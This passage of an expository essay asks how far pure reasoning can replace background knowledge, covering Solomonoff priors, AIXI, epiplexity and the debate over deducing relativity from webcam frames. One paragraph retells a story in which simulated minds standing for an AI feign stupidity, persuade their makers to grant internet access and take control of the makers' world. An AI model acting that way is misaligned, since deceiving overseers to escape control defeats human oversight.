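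The choice of machine is therefore a prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) give the extreme example of a machine that has no programs of m bits or fewer. With such a machine, nothing guarantees that the mind will make fewer than m mistakes. Lenat's program AM shows the same dependence in practice, since its format suited mathematics but not rules of thumb.

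A bad choice of prior does more harm to an agent that acts than to one that only predicts. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's prior and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. They constructed a prior under which AIXI expects to receive zero reward forever if it ever departs from a fixed way of behaving. As long as that behaviour brings a tolerable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers its mistake.

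This matters because a world model has to cover actions the mind hasn't tried. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of other actions. Leike and Hutter point out that making the agent explore more can help. So besides a prior, the free experimenter needs some curiosity, or at least a rule that makes it try things.

Researchers have looked for a natural machine that would remove the arbitrariness. One proposal accepts only machines that a short program can imitate on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Supporters answer the worry about language by saying that different versions of the method converge, and the worry about uncomputability by saying that usable approximations exist. Neth finds that these approximations don't always converge with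 one another, so a reasoner that has to rely on them can't count on convergence to resolve the worry about language.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. People sometimes cite it as proof that no general reasoner is possible.

A small example shows why. Each jar may or may not contain water, air and salt, which makes eight kinds of jar. A rule about rust assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Suppose the mind tests seven kinds. Only two rules fit all seven results, and they disagree about the eighth kind. If the mind considers all 256 rules equally plausible, it can predict the eighth result no better than chance. If it has tested only five kinds, eight rules remain, and four of them predict rust for any given untested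 kind, so its prediction for that kind is also no better than chance.

The theorem therefore shows that a learner needs an inductive bias, but not that the bias has to contain facts about water or iron. Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, and that is enough to escape the theorem in a world where short programs describe what happens. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real learning problems have this kind of structure. Almost all long strings are patternless, so no short program prints them, but such strings are rare in the data that people want to learn from.

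The knowledge-first side could reply that this is a fact about the world, which the reasoner has to assume. That is correct, but it is a single, very general assumption that contains far less knowledge than an encyclopedia. A reasoner with only a bias towards simplicity may still need far more data than one that has read the encyclopedia.

### How much data knowledge saves

A standard result in learning theory gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a learner considers only hypotheses it can write in K bits, of which there are at most 2^K, and picks one that agrees with all m examples it has seen. The result gives a value of m large enough to make this hypothesis likely to be a good one.

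Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction e of cases. The chance that a particular bad hypothesis agrees with m random examples is at most (1 − e)^m, which is less than e^(−em) if the base on the right is the number 2.718. To avoid confusion, write this as exp(−em). The chance that at least one of the bad hypotheses agrees with all the examples is then at most 2^K × exp(−em). The learner wants this to be no more than some small number d, which gives

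m = (K ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e

When e and d are both 0.01, the learner has at least a 99% chance of finding a hypothesis that is right at least 99% of the time. The table compares two learners. The first needs 8,000 bits to write the correct hypothesis, about as much as 1,000 letters of plain text. The second needs only 100 bits because it has background knowledge.

| | K = 8,000 bits | K = 100 bits |
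|---|---|---|
| Examples required by the formula | about 555,000 | about 7,400 |
| Yes-or-no experiments, if each rules out half of the hypotheses | 8,000 | 100 |
| Hypotheses to search | about 10^2408 | about 10^30 |

Knowledge reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of 75. A learner without it would need 555,000, but could collect them in less than a week at one observation a second. Knowledge reduces the computation in a blind search by a far larger factor, so on these figures computation is a much bigger problem than data for a reasoner without background knowledge.

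In this example, choosing experiments well can save even more data than knowledge does. A mind that could always find an experiment whose result would rule out half of its remaining hypotheses would need only 8,000 experiments. In practice it often couldn't find one, and working out which experiment to do would also take a great deal of computation.

The formula assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases on which the learner is later tested. A week of watching one gate doesn't provide independent examples, since each second looks much like the one before. The formula also assumes that the observations contain no errors, that one of the hypotheses is exactly right, and that the learner can find a hypothesis that fits, however much computation that takes. The number of examples it gives is always enough, but many learners will need fewer.

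The assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those considered matters most for background knowledge, because knowledge reduces the number of examples needed by excluding hypotheses, and it may exclude the correct one. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that a metal lost a substance called phlogiston when it turned into something like rust. Someone who had learned this would have found it harder to arrive at the idea that iron takes something up from the air than someone who knew no chemistry.

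### Whether a learner can acquire a new concept

The mind described so far could state the correct hypothesis from the beginning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that any learner must be able to do this. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out his argument, following the philosopher Georges Rey. On this account, all learning consists of forming and confirming hypotheses, and a learner can form a hypothesis only by combining concepts it already has. But most concepts expressed by a single simple word, such as "dog", have no definition in terms of other concepts, so a child could learn the concept of a dog only by confirming a hypothesis that already contained it. Fodor concluded that nearly all such concepts must be innate.

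If he was right, a mind that has no concept of a gas can never learn that a gas takes part in rusting. It can only combine concepts it already has, such as brown, wet and heavy.

Susan Carey, a psychologist at Harvard, rejects the first two steps. Some learning doesn't involve testing hypotheses. A rat that eats an unfamiliar food and later feels sick will avoid that food afterwards, without comparing explanations. She also argues that learners can acquire new basic concepts that they can't define in terms of their old ones, through a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

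Her main example is number. Young children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean, so the words begin as placeholders with a fixed order but little other meaning. The children then slowly learn, one at a time, which words go with one, two and three objects. Eventually they notice that the next word in the list goes with one more object. This gives "seven" an exact meaning that none of their earlier concepts could express. The mind in the rust case might similarly write "X" for whatever makes the rusted nail heavier, and then learn what X does in other jars.

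Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, gives reasons to doubt that children learn number the way Carey describes, and considers other ways language might help. In Carey's example, children also get the list of number words from other people, so the example shows that a learner can go beyond its first concepts with help from its culture.

A universal programming language needs only a small set of basic instructions to express every possible program, including one that simulates a gas. Solomonoff's mind can therefore state every computable hypothesis from the start, so Fodor's requirement doesn't exclude any of them. Nor does the mind need a large stock of innate concepts, since the instructions needn't mention gases, dogs or anything else in particular.

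Rey makes a related distinction in defending Fodor. He says that people possess a concept if they could come to use it after some process of development, and manifest it if they can use it now. Carey replies that possession in this sense is empty, because even someone who thinks almost nothing is innate would agree that people possess every concept they ever learn. The universal language supports her, since a mind may be able in principle to write a program for gases and still be unable to find it in a trillion years.

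Learning can make useful programs shorter. Once the mind has written a routine for gases, it can reuse that routine under a short name, which makes hypotheses about candles, bubbles and breathing shorter and easier to find. So Fodor is right that the language never becomes able to express anything new, and Carey is right that the learner gains something it could not use before. This doesn't settle whether a program that predicts how gases behave contains the concept of a gas, which was also Smith's worry about Cyc, but correct predictions are enough for building a world model.

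### Knowledge from computation

The usual mathematical theories of information can't easily explain what the mind gains by writing such a routine. By these theories, the output of a short program contains little information beyond the program itself, however long the program takes to run. By this standard, the theorems of geometry add almost no information to the axioms, and a system such as AlphaZero, which learned games from little more than their rules, ended up with almost no information beyond what was in the rules and its learning method.

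Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this result depends on an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure for limited observers, which they call epiplexity. Take an observer that can use only programs that run within a time limit T. Among these, find the program P that minimises

length of P + expected number of bits needed to describe the data using P

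When the sum is at its minimum, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second term is the part that still looks random to the observer. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program helps to predict them. An endless 010101 sequence also has very little, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Epiplexity is high when predicting the data well takes a long and complicated program.

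Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create structure of this kind. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, and a rule that computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

Three rules of about the same length gave very different results. Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, and the models soon learned to predict it. Rule 30 produces rows that look random, and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and the models improved slowly and kept improving. These patterns aren't written in the rule itself, but knowing about them helps to predict the result.

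In another experiment, the models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 with some of the starting cells hidden. The training they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if they were trying every combination. As with the secret code, the answer can't be reached gradually.

Further experiments with rule 54 suggest when the additional structure is useful. One kind of model predicted the final row directly, and another worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the first kind did better, probably by learning about more and more of the travelling patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, the second kind suddenly overtook it, and the measured epiplexity fell. Finzi and colleagues think the second kind had found the simple rule and was applying it step by step. A reasoner needs a large collection of regularities only when it lacks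 the computation to run the laws.

People, and any machine they can build, are in the second position with regard to rust. In principle a program could predict the state of the gate by simulating every atom in it. Finzi and colleagues accept that very short programs of this kind might describe all natural data, but think no physically possible observer could do the computation needed to use them. On this view, Anderson's complaint that nobody can reconstruct the universe from its laws is about the limits of computers.

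Both sides can use this result. A reasoner that knows some laws can run them on small cases and learn new regularities from the results, without making any new observations. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) applies the same idea to physics, where processing data can reveal structure that a limited observer couldn't otherwise use. This supports the reasoning-first side. But the process takes a lot of computation, and learning from a textbook avoids much of it.

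Text also did well when Finzi and colleagues compared different kinds of data using the same computing budget. A collection of web text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, and both had more than a set of small images, in which over 99% of the information looked random to the models. This may help explain why pretraining on text is useful for so many other tasks. But the figures depend on how the data are presented. Converting images into a more compact code greatly increased their epiplexity.

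Even the order of the data can matter. The researchers trained some models on chess games with the moves before the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. The models trained on it solved chess puzzles as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which player was ahead.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, but that structure may be useless for a particular purpose. A mind could learn a lot about chess and still know nothing about rust. Searching through all programs is impossible, so the estimates come from neural networks, and a better learning method might find structure that these networks missed. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) adds that epiplexity describes what structure is available in principle but leaves out the resources needed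 to learn it.

The measure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of a market simulator's output can collapse for a learner that is given the simulator's code. The same would apply to a simulated world in which iron rusts. A learner that sees only nails rusting has to discover the chemistry, but one that can read and run the code has much less left to discover.

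## Could general relativity be guessed from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky claims in *That Alien Message*, a short story he published online in 2008, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which matter bends space and time, and a falling apple follows the straightest available path through them. If the claim is right, a good enough reasoner could work out a great deal from very few observations, as supporters of the reasoning-first view hope.

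### The story

The story is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on one of our IQ tests and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star a second, each by a factor of exactly 256. People write the changes down as bits and notice that the bits come in groups of 32 and the pattern nearly repeats after every 512 groups. They conclude that the bits form a grid, like a picture, with 512 groups in each row. After 256 rows, or about four million bits, the stars stop changing.

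Scientists spend ten years on this one picture and narrow the explanations to two. Either it shows objects in five-dimensional space, or it encodes a cellular automaton. To check that they aren't just fitting the data, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Then a second picture arrives, which fits small movements of the objects and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third, ten years later, shows how the movements change speed and leads to a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as everyone expects.

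The people conclude that they live in a computer simulation and that its makers think far more slowly than they do. They pretend to be stupid, talk the makers into giving them internet access, and build their own machines in the makers' world. This takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the makers. In this analogy, the people represent an AI and the makers represent humans.

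But the people in the story have lived in a physical world, and they bring thousands of years of mathematics, physics and code-breaking to the first picture, as readers of *That Alien Message* objected in the comments. Yudkowsky had partly answered them in advance. He thinks that minds that had never seen a solid object drawn on a flat surface would still have invented the mathematics of projection, and that people who had never seen a ball speed up would still have invented calculus for some other purpose. His historical example is Bernhard Riemann, who worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it.

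This is a reasonable answer to the knowledge-first argument that reasoning is poor at supplying hypotheses, since mathematics can supply some of them. But the example isn't entirely free of experience, because Riemann was extending work on curved surfaces by Carl Friedrich Gauss, who had spent years surveying the Kingdom of Hanover.

### How much a perfect reasoner could extract

Yudkowsky accepts a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but thinks people greatly underestimate it. A perfect reasoner can expect each new bit to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Repeated parts of a message add no information. A bit also gives no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner thinks possible. Solomonoff's method would reach this limit, and the people in the story fall far short of it.

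One picture in the story has 4,194,304 bits. If every bit halved the remaining possibilities, the picture could single out one hypothesis from 2^4,194,304, but only about 2^8,000 hypotheses fit into a kilobyte. The picture therefore has more than enough bits under this limit. The condition about correlation is more of a problem, because a million bits about the colour of an apple may have almost no connection with the curvature of space.

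Yudkowsky concluded from this argument that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. He allowed that it might rank Newtonian mechanics higher, but thought it would still be directly considering relativity. He added that it might even guess relativity from the first frame if it saw how a bent blade of grass holds itself up.

One reader suggested testing this by giving a few frames to a computable approximation of Solomonoff's method. Yudkowsky replied that an AI capable of passing such a test would kill everyone unless somebody had already worked out how to make it friendly. That leaves only argument and calculation for judging the claim.

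### What three frames show

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, examines Yudkowsky's claim. Titotal takes it to mean that three frames would make Newtonian gravity very probable, and that one frame of an apple plus one of grass would make relativity fairly probable. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but titotal thought that merely coming up with a theory isn't worth much, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations.

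Suppose the AI has already worked out how the numbers from the camera form a picture, which isn't easy. If the apple turns slightly between the first two frames, points near its middle move further than points near its edge, and some markings disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions would look like this, so the AI might guess that space has three dimensions. A third frame lets it compare how far the apple moved between each frame and the next, and notice that the apple is speeding up.

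At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 mm by the second frame and 22 mm by the third. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the apple moves about 5 pixels and then about 16 more, so its acceleration is about 11 pixels per frame per frame. The AI can't convert this into metres and seconds, because it doesn't know how big the apple is or how much time passes between frames.

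The AI also can't tell from three frames whether the acceleration is constant. Some constant acceleration fits any three positions, just as some straight line passes through any two points, so the AI needs a fourth frame to test the idea. After a few more frames it can be fairly sure, and then, as titotal points out, it learns less from each new frame. A better camera wouldn't necessarily help either, since extra pixels are useless if they don't capture relevant information.

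### Simpler theories that fit

A constant downward acceleration is all the AI needs to predict the next frame. Newton's theory claims much more. It holds that any two masses m and M at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = GmM / r²

where G is a constant. The frames fit many other explanations. Perhaps the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or falling depends on some hidden property like electric charge, or objects simply speed up until something stops them. The camera might also be in an accelerating spaceship, a possibility that was important to Einstein. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the AI has to suppose that there is an unseen object more than 10^25 times as massive as the apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres below the picture.

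Two apples falling side by side attract each other too weakly for us to see them approach, so adding a second apple seems to weaken the case for Newton's theory. For apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons. In ten seconds each would move about a nanometre, or a dozen times the width of a hydrogen atom. (titotal gives a smaller distance, having forgotten to divide the force by the mass.) A slight draught would move them more. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s using lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

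A clever reasoner might still imagine a planet below the picture. A commenter on titotal's post added that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence spreading out from a point covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that the AI might consider such a law, but saw no evidence in the frames that gravity varies with distance. The sizes of the effects support titotal's point. The table shows how far each effect moves an apple by the third frame.

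| Effect | Distance | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The fall itself | 2.2 cm | 22 |
| Extra fall because gravity is stronger closer to the Earth | 2.5 × 10^−11 m | 2.5 × 10^−8 |
| Attraction of another apple half a metre away | 6 × 10^−14 m | 6 × 10^−11 |
| Relativistic correction | 5 × 10^−20 m | 5 × 10^−17 |

As a rough estimate, relativity changes the fall by a fraction gh/c², where g is the acceleration, h is the distance fallen and c is the speed of light. For a fall of 2.2 cm, this is about 2 parts in 10^18, which shifts the apple by about one thirty-thousandth of the width of a proton. Even if the AI could locate the apple to a hundredth of a pixel, the shift would be more than a hundred trillion times too small to detect. Early tests of relativity used Mercury's orbit and starlight passing close to the sun, where the effects were still only tiny fractions of a degree.

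The blade of grass doesn't help much. How far it droops depends on its weight divided by its stiffness. If gravity were twice as strong and the blade twice as stiff, the picture would look the same. The AI isn't given the weight or the stiffness, and the stiffness depends on structures inside the plant too small for a webcam to show.

titotal's post also included a trick, which was that the pictures of the apple and the grass were computer-generated by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. Such pictures therefore don't imply either theory, and the AI would have to consider that it might be looking at a simulation with its own physics. One commenter replied that a program able to draw a convincing apple is much more complicated than the laws of physics, so a reasoner that prefers simple explanations might still favour the real laws.

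### Whether relativity is as simple as Newton's theory

If two theories predict the same pixels, further frames of the same sort can't change their relative odds, so their priors decide which one ranks higher. Newton's theory looks simpler, but another commenter on titotal's post suspected that this is only because people learn flat geometry first. The main equation of general relativity is short:

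Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν

The left side of the equation describes the curvature of space and time, plus a constant, Λ, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. titotal replied that the equation is ugly when written out in full, and that a programmer who wanted to simulate a falling apple would just use a constant acceleration. The commenter answered that a theory can be slow to calculate with and still be short to state, and Solomonoff's prior favors theories based only on how short they are.

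By the end of the exchange, titotal accepted that relativity may have been the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electricity, but not for an AI with three frames. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

Constant acceleration is simpler than either Newton's theory or general relativity, so the comparison between those two matters less than it seems. Another commenter reported an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits. If a rule for constant acceleration took 50 bits, Solomonoff's prior would give it 2^450 (about 10^135) times as much weight as those laws. Relativity would still be among the AI's hypotheses, but it would rank far below constant acceleration.

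### What else is in the picture

That calculation uses only the apple's position in each frame. Real frames also show its colour and shadow, and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. Three uncompressed high-definition frames contain about 19 megabytes. One commenter thought that general relativity, or quantum field theory (the modern theory of matter and light), would fit into less than a kilobyte. If so, the frames contain nearly 20,000 times as much data as the AI would need to write the theory down.

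Much of this data is redundant because the three frames are nearly identical, and much of the rest is camera noise. What remains could still be far more than a kilobyte. But a longer theory is only preferable if it shortens the rest of the description by more than the length it adds, and for the apple's fall, relativity shortens it no more than a constant acceleration does.

As with the rusty gate, a program that reproduces the frames must specify the scene as well as the general laws, including a planet, an apple, a light source and a camera, and where they all are. Another commenter expected these details to take many more bits than the laws. Solomonoff's prior depends on the total number of bits, so it might favour strange laws that make the scene easy to describe, such as those of a flat world containing one red patch. The first commenter replied that the details might fit into a megabyte,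 which is still less than the frames contain.

With unlimited computing power, a program might describe the webcam's frames in far fewer bits by simulating a whole universe from the beginning and then pointing to the webcam. Picking out one litre of space and one thirtieth of a second from the history of the observable universe takes only about 340 bits. But the program would also have to record the chance events that led to this particular apple, and nobody knows how many bits that would take.

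Probably the best argument for Yudkowsky's claim came from another comment on the post, which argued that a world with only Newton's mechanics couldn't contain apples or grass, since they depend on chemistry and nuclear reactions. A reasoner that could simulate universes might therefore favour the real laws because they explain why apples exist, even though simpler rules explain an apple's fall just as well. But no physically possible computer could run these simulations. The argument also supports quantum physics more strongly than general relativity, because a quantum world with Newton's gravity might produce very similar apples.

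An AI that somebody could build would need a shorter route, and light looks more promising than gravity. Suppose the AI worked out from the shadows and reflections that light is an electromagnetic wave. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for such waves, published in the 1860s, contain a fixed speed of light. If every observer measures the same speed, special relativity follows, and looking for a theory of gravity consistent with it could lead to general relativity.

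The AI would have trouble getting to Maxwell's equations. It can explain the shadows, the shine on the apple and the drops of water by assuming that light travels in straight lines and bends where it enters water, without treating light as a wave. Nothing in the frames shows what electric charges or magnets do. Light travels 10,000 kilometres between frames, so its speed looks infinite.

The camera also reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow light and a mixture of red and green can produce the same three numbers, so the AI can't recover the full spectrum, from which it might have learned something about atoms. The commenter who had suggested using the apple's spectrum agreed with titotal that the problem would be much harder without a spectrograph.

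*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another response to Yudkowsky's claim, argues that a system must make its inferences one after another, and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge that came from somewhere else. The steps from light to relativity look short to people who know where they lead, but an AI that didn't know would have a great many other paths to try. Still, it could create some of the knowledge it reuses by doing mathematics before it saw any video.

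### Listing, ranking and knowing

Whether the claim is true depends on what it means to have relativity as a hypothesis. If the AI only has to list it, the claim is probably true but has little to do with the apple. Solomonoff's ideal reasoner lists every computable theory before it sees the first frame, and a superintelligence that had explored geometry might well have thought of curved space and time too. Yudkowsky claimed slightly more, that the AI would be directly considering relativity. This is also plausible if the AI has enough computing power to consider millions of theories at once, because seeing something fall is a reason to think about theories of falling.

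Ranking relativity highly is much harder. An AI that judges theories by the apple's movement should prefer constant acceleration by an enormous margin. A reasoner that could simulate whole universes might rank relativity higher, but that depends on how many bits it takes to describe the scene, which nobody has worked out.

To know that relativity is true, the AI would have to be confident enough to rely on predictions that simpler theories don't make, for instance when setting the clock on a navigation satellite. Three frames of an apple can't justify that confidence in any AI we could build.

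So the claim holds only if it means that a reasoner could think of relativity. Thinking of a theory is still useful, because the reasoner can then work out how to test it. Relativity predicts that a clock at the top of a tower runs faster than one at the bottom, by the fraction gh/c². For a height of 22.5 metres, this is about 2.5 parts in 10^15. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka detected the effect at Harvard in 1960 using gamma rays. An AI with only a webcam could have planned this experiment, but it would have needed someone else to carry it out.

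## What physicists have derived from first principles

Einstein reached general relativity with very little new data, though he had far more to work with than three video frames of a falling apple. Other physicists have also tried to work out how the world behaves from a few general principles. Some succeeded and some failed badly, but all of them started with a good deal of knowledge.

### Descartes and colliding balls

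René Descartes published his laws of motion in 1644 and based them on the nature of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Physics* describes his science as part of a larger system that included his metaphysics. He argued that God doesn't change and so keeps the total quantity of motion in the world constant. Descartes calculated this quantity by multiplying each body's size by its speed. The University of Western Ontario's *Descartes, Principles II.33-40* continues the argument from the premise that two bodies can't occupy the same place. A body that runs into another must therefore push it along, bounce back, or stop and transfer its motion, and the total can't increase in any of these cases.

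Descartes worked out seven rules for collisions. According to the fourth, a smaller body can never move a larger one at rest, however fast it arrives. The smaller body bounces back at its original speed.

Suppose a 1 kg ball rolls at 3 m/s into a 2 kg ball at rest. If the balls are perfectly springy, the heavy one moves off at 2 m/s and the light one bounces back at 1 m/s. Descartes's total of mass times speed is 3 before the collision and 5 after it, so it isn't constant. Momentum, which counts backward motion as negative, is 3 before and 4 − 1 = 3 after.

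Descartes's rules also contradict each other. To someone moving alongside the light ball at 3 m/s, that ball is at rest and the heavy one is approaching. Under his fifth rule, the two balls then move off together, so whether they separate would depend on the observer's motion.

In the 1650s Christiaan Huygens found the correct rules for collisions by imagining them on a smoothly moving boat and assuming that the same laws hold there as on the shore. He also reasoned from principles, but people had already tested this principle in everyday life, whenever they dropped something on a canal boat. Descartes knew that everyday collisions didn't seem to follow his rules. He replied that real bodies are never perfectly hard or isolated from their surroundings, and the French edition of his book includes advice to trust the proofs over the senses.

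### Dirac's unwanted solutions

In 1928 Paul Dirac was looking for an equation for the electron that agreed with both quantum mechanics and special relativity. In relativity, the energy E of a particle with mass m and momentum p satisfies

E² = (pc)² + (mc²)²

where c is the speed of light. Dirac wanted an equation for E itself, so he tried E = a·pc + b·mc². Squaring this gives the right answer only if

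a² = 1, b² = 1 and ab + ba = 0

No ordinary numbers meet all three conditions. Matrices, which are tables of numbers with their own rule for multiplication, can meet them because ab and ba may differ. Dirac needed four-by-four matrices to cover all three directions of space.

Dirac's equation correctly gave the electron's spin and the strength of its magnetism, neither of which he had put in. But it also had solutions with negative energy, much as x² = 4 has the solution −2. In 1930 he suggested that electrons fill nearly all the negative-energy states, and that a gap among them would look like a particle with positive charge. The proton was the only positive particle then known, so he proposed that the gaps were protons.

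Other physicists soon found problems with this. Hermann Weyl showed that a gap must have the same mass as an electron, whereas a proton is about 1,800 times heavier. Robert Oppenheimer calculated that if the gaps were protons, ordinary atoms would destroy themselves almost at once. In 1931 Dirac predicted a new particle instead, the "anti-electron". Carl Anderson, who wasn't looking for it, found its track the next year while photographing cosmic rays.

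Dirac's prediction of the positron is one of the best examples of reasoning that led to something nobody had seen, but his premises summed up many observations. Physicists had built quantum mechanics to explain decades of measurements of the light from atoms. The same measurements had led Wolfgang Pauli to the rule that no two electrons can share a state, and without that rule the negative-energy states couldn't fill up. Dirac's knowledge also misled him for a while, because he tried to explain the gaps in those states as a particle he already knew.

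### Eddington's 136 and 137

The astronomer Arthur Eddington, who helped confirm general relativity during the 1919 solar eclipse, tried to derive the fine-structure constant using Dirac's matrices. This constant measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. It is a pure number, the same in any system of units, so it seemed a good candidate for derivation by thought alone. Eddington worked with its inverse, whose measured value is about 137.

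A table of four rows and four columns has 16 entries. *On Arthur Eddington's Theory of Everything* (2015) gives the formula he built on this number:

16 + ½ × 16 × (16 − 1) = 136

As measurements continued to indicate 137, Eddington looked for a fault in his theory. *How vacuum fluctuations determine the properties of the vacuum* (2018) reports that he added one more degree of freedom, for the motion of the electron around the proton. According to *Eddington & Uncertainty*, he changed to 137 in 1930, went back to 136 in 1931, and then settled on 137.

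Arthur Eddington claimed to have derived 137, as the inverse of the fine-structure constant, by "pure deduction" from accepted hypotheses. *Oscar Klein and Gauge Theory* describes a conference where he presented his theory and other physicists told him that his approach contradicted ordinary quantum mechanics and relativity. *Sir Arthur Eddington and the Foundations of Modern Physics* finds that his last book assumes the constant as a first principle. The inverse is about 137.036, according to *Attempts at a determination of the fine-structure constant from first principles* (2014), so it isn't a whole number.

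In 1931 Hans Bethe and two colleagues published a parody that derived the temperature of absolute zero, −273 °C, from the fact that 2 × 137 − 1 = 273. The match has to be a coincidence, because the size of a degree Celsius depends on the freezing and boiling points of water.

Dirac also changed his mind, but because calculations with his own equation ruled out the proton, and he named the new particle before he knew of any sign of it. Eddington changed his answer to match the measurements, and a measurement of 137 is no evidence for a method that can produce either 136 or 137 as needed.

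### How Einstein reached general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses Einstein's work as a test case for what AI can discover. He divides it into three periods, following the historian John Norton.

The first began in 1907, when Einstein was writing a review of special relativity and wanted to extend the theory to accelerated motion. He realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. Conversely, someone in a closed box accelerating upwards through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor as they do on Earth.

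Everyone knew that heavy and light objects fall alike, but in Newton's theory this is a coincidence. For a falling object,

m_i × a = m_g × g

where a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. The inertial mass m_i measures how hard the object is to accelerate, and the gravitational mass m_g measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. All objects fall alike only if these two masses are equal, and experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion. In the accelerating box, there is no coincidence to explain, because the floor is simply rising to meet everything at once. Einstein proposed that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. This is the *equivalence principle*.

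A beam of light crossing the box would seem to curve downwards, because the floor rises while the light crosses. The principle therefore implies that gravity should bend light too. A similar argument shows that gravity slows clocks.

In 1912 Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. Grossmann found Riemann's work on curved spaces, and together they came very close to the right equations. The equations also had to reproduce Newton's law when gravity is weak and unchanging. Einstein and Grossmann wrongly concluded that theirs didn't, because they made a mistaken assumption about what such weak gravity would look like. In 1913 they published a different theory, with equations that had no clear geometrical meaning.

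Mercury's orbit turns slowly, and Newton's theory left about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's 1913 theory accounted for only 18 of them. It also failed for rotating frames of reference, and he abandoned it in 1915. That November he sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks. The third explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on 25 November, contained the final field equations.

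Einstein relied on a lot of earlier work:

| What Einstein used | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The equality of the two kinds of mass | Experiments from Galileo to Loránd Eötvös |
| The idea of a field with its own equations | Michael Faraday and Maxwell |
| Special relativity | Einstein's work of 1905, and Hermann Minkowski's geometry of space and time |
| The mathematics of curved spaces | Riemann and his successors, through Grossmann |
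| A way to describe energy, momentum and pressure together | Max von Laue |
| Newton's law, as a limit the theory had to reproduce | More than two centuries of astronomy |
| The unexplained part of Mercury's motion | Urbain Le Verrier and later astronomers |

Einstein mostly added a new way of connecting existing knowledge. He took the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a clue to what gravity is. He treated free fall as motion along the straightest path through curved spacetime, and he concluded that the energy of gravity must itself produce gravity. Then he found equations that met all his requirements.

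Einstein's job as a patent examiner may also have helped him. *LLMs Can't Jump and They Shouldn't Have To*, an unsigned blog post, cites the historian Peter Galison's point that Einstein had examined patents for synchronising distant clocks, a problem central to special relativity. It also notes that historians dispute how much this mattered.

Einstein's principles also left room for other theories. Gunnar Nordström developed one in 1912 and 1913 that was consistent with special relativity, and in its later form all bodies fell alike. Physicists couldn't rule it out by mathematics and needed observations to do so. It gave the wrong motion for Mercury, and it predicted that gravity wouldn't bend light, but starlight was observed to bend near the sun.

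### Zahavy's argument about the jump

In a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew scientific discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction from them. He thought no logical path led from experience to the axioms. Zahavy argues that today's language models can't make this jump.

He uses three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. For example, iron rusts in damp air, so an iron gate standing in damp air will rust. *Induction* infers a rule from many cases, such as many rusty gates. *Abduction* proposes an explanation for a surprising result. If a nail weighs more after it rusts, for example, it may have taken up something from the air.

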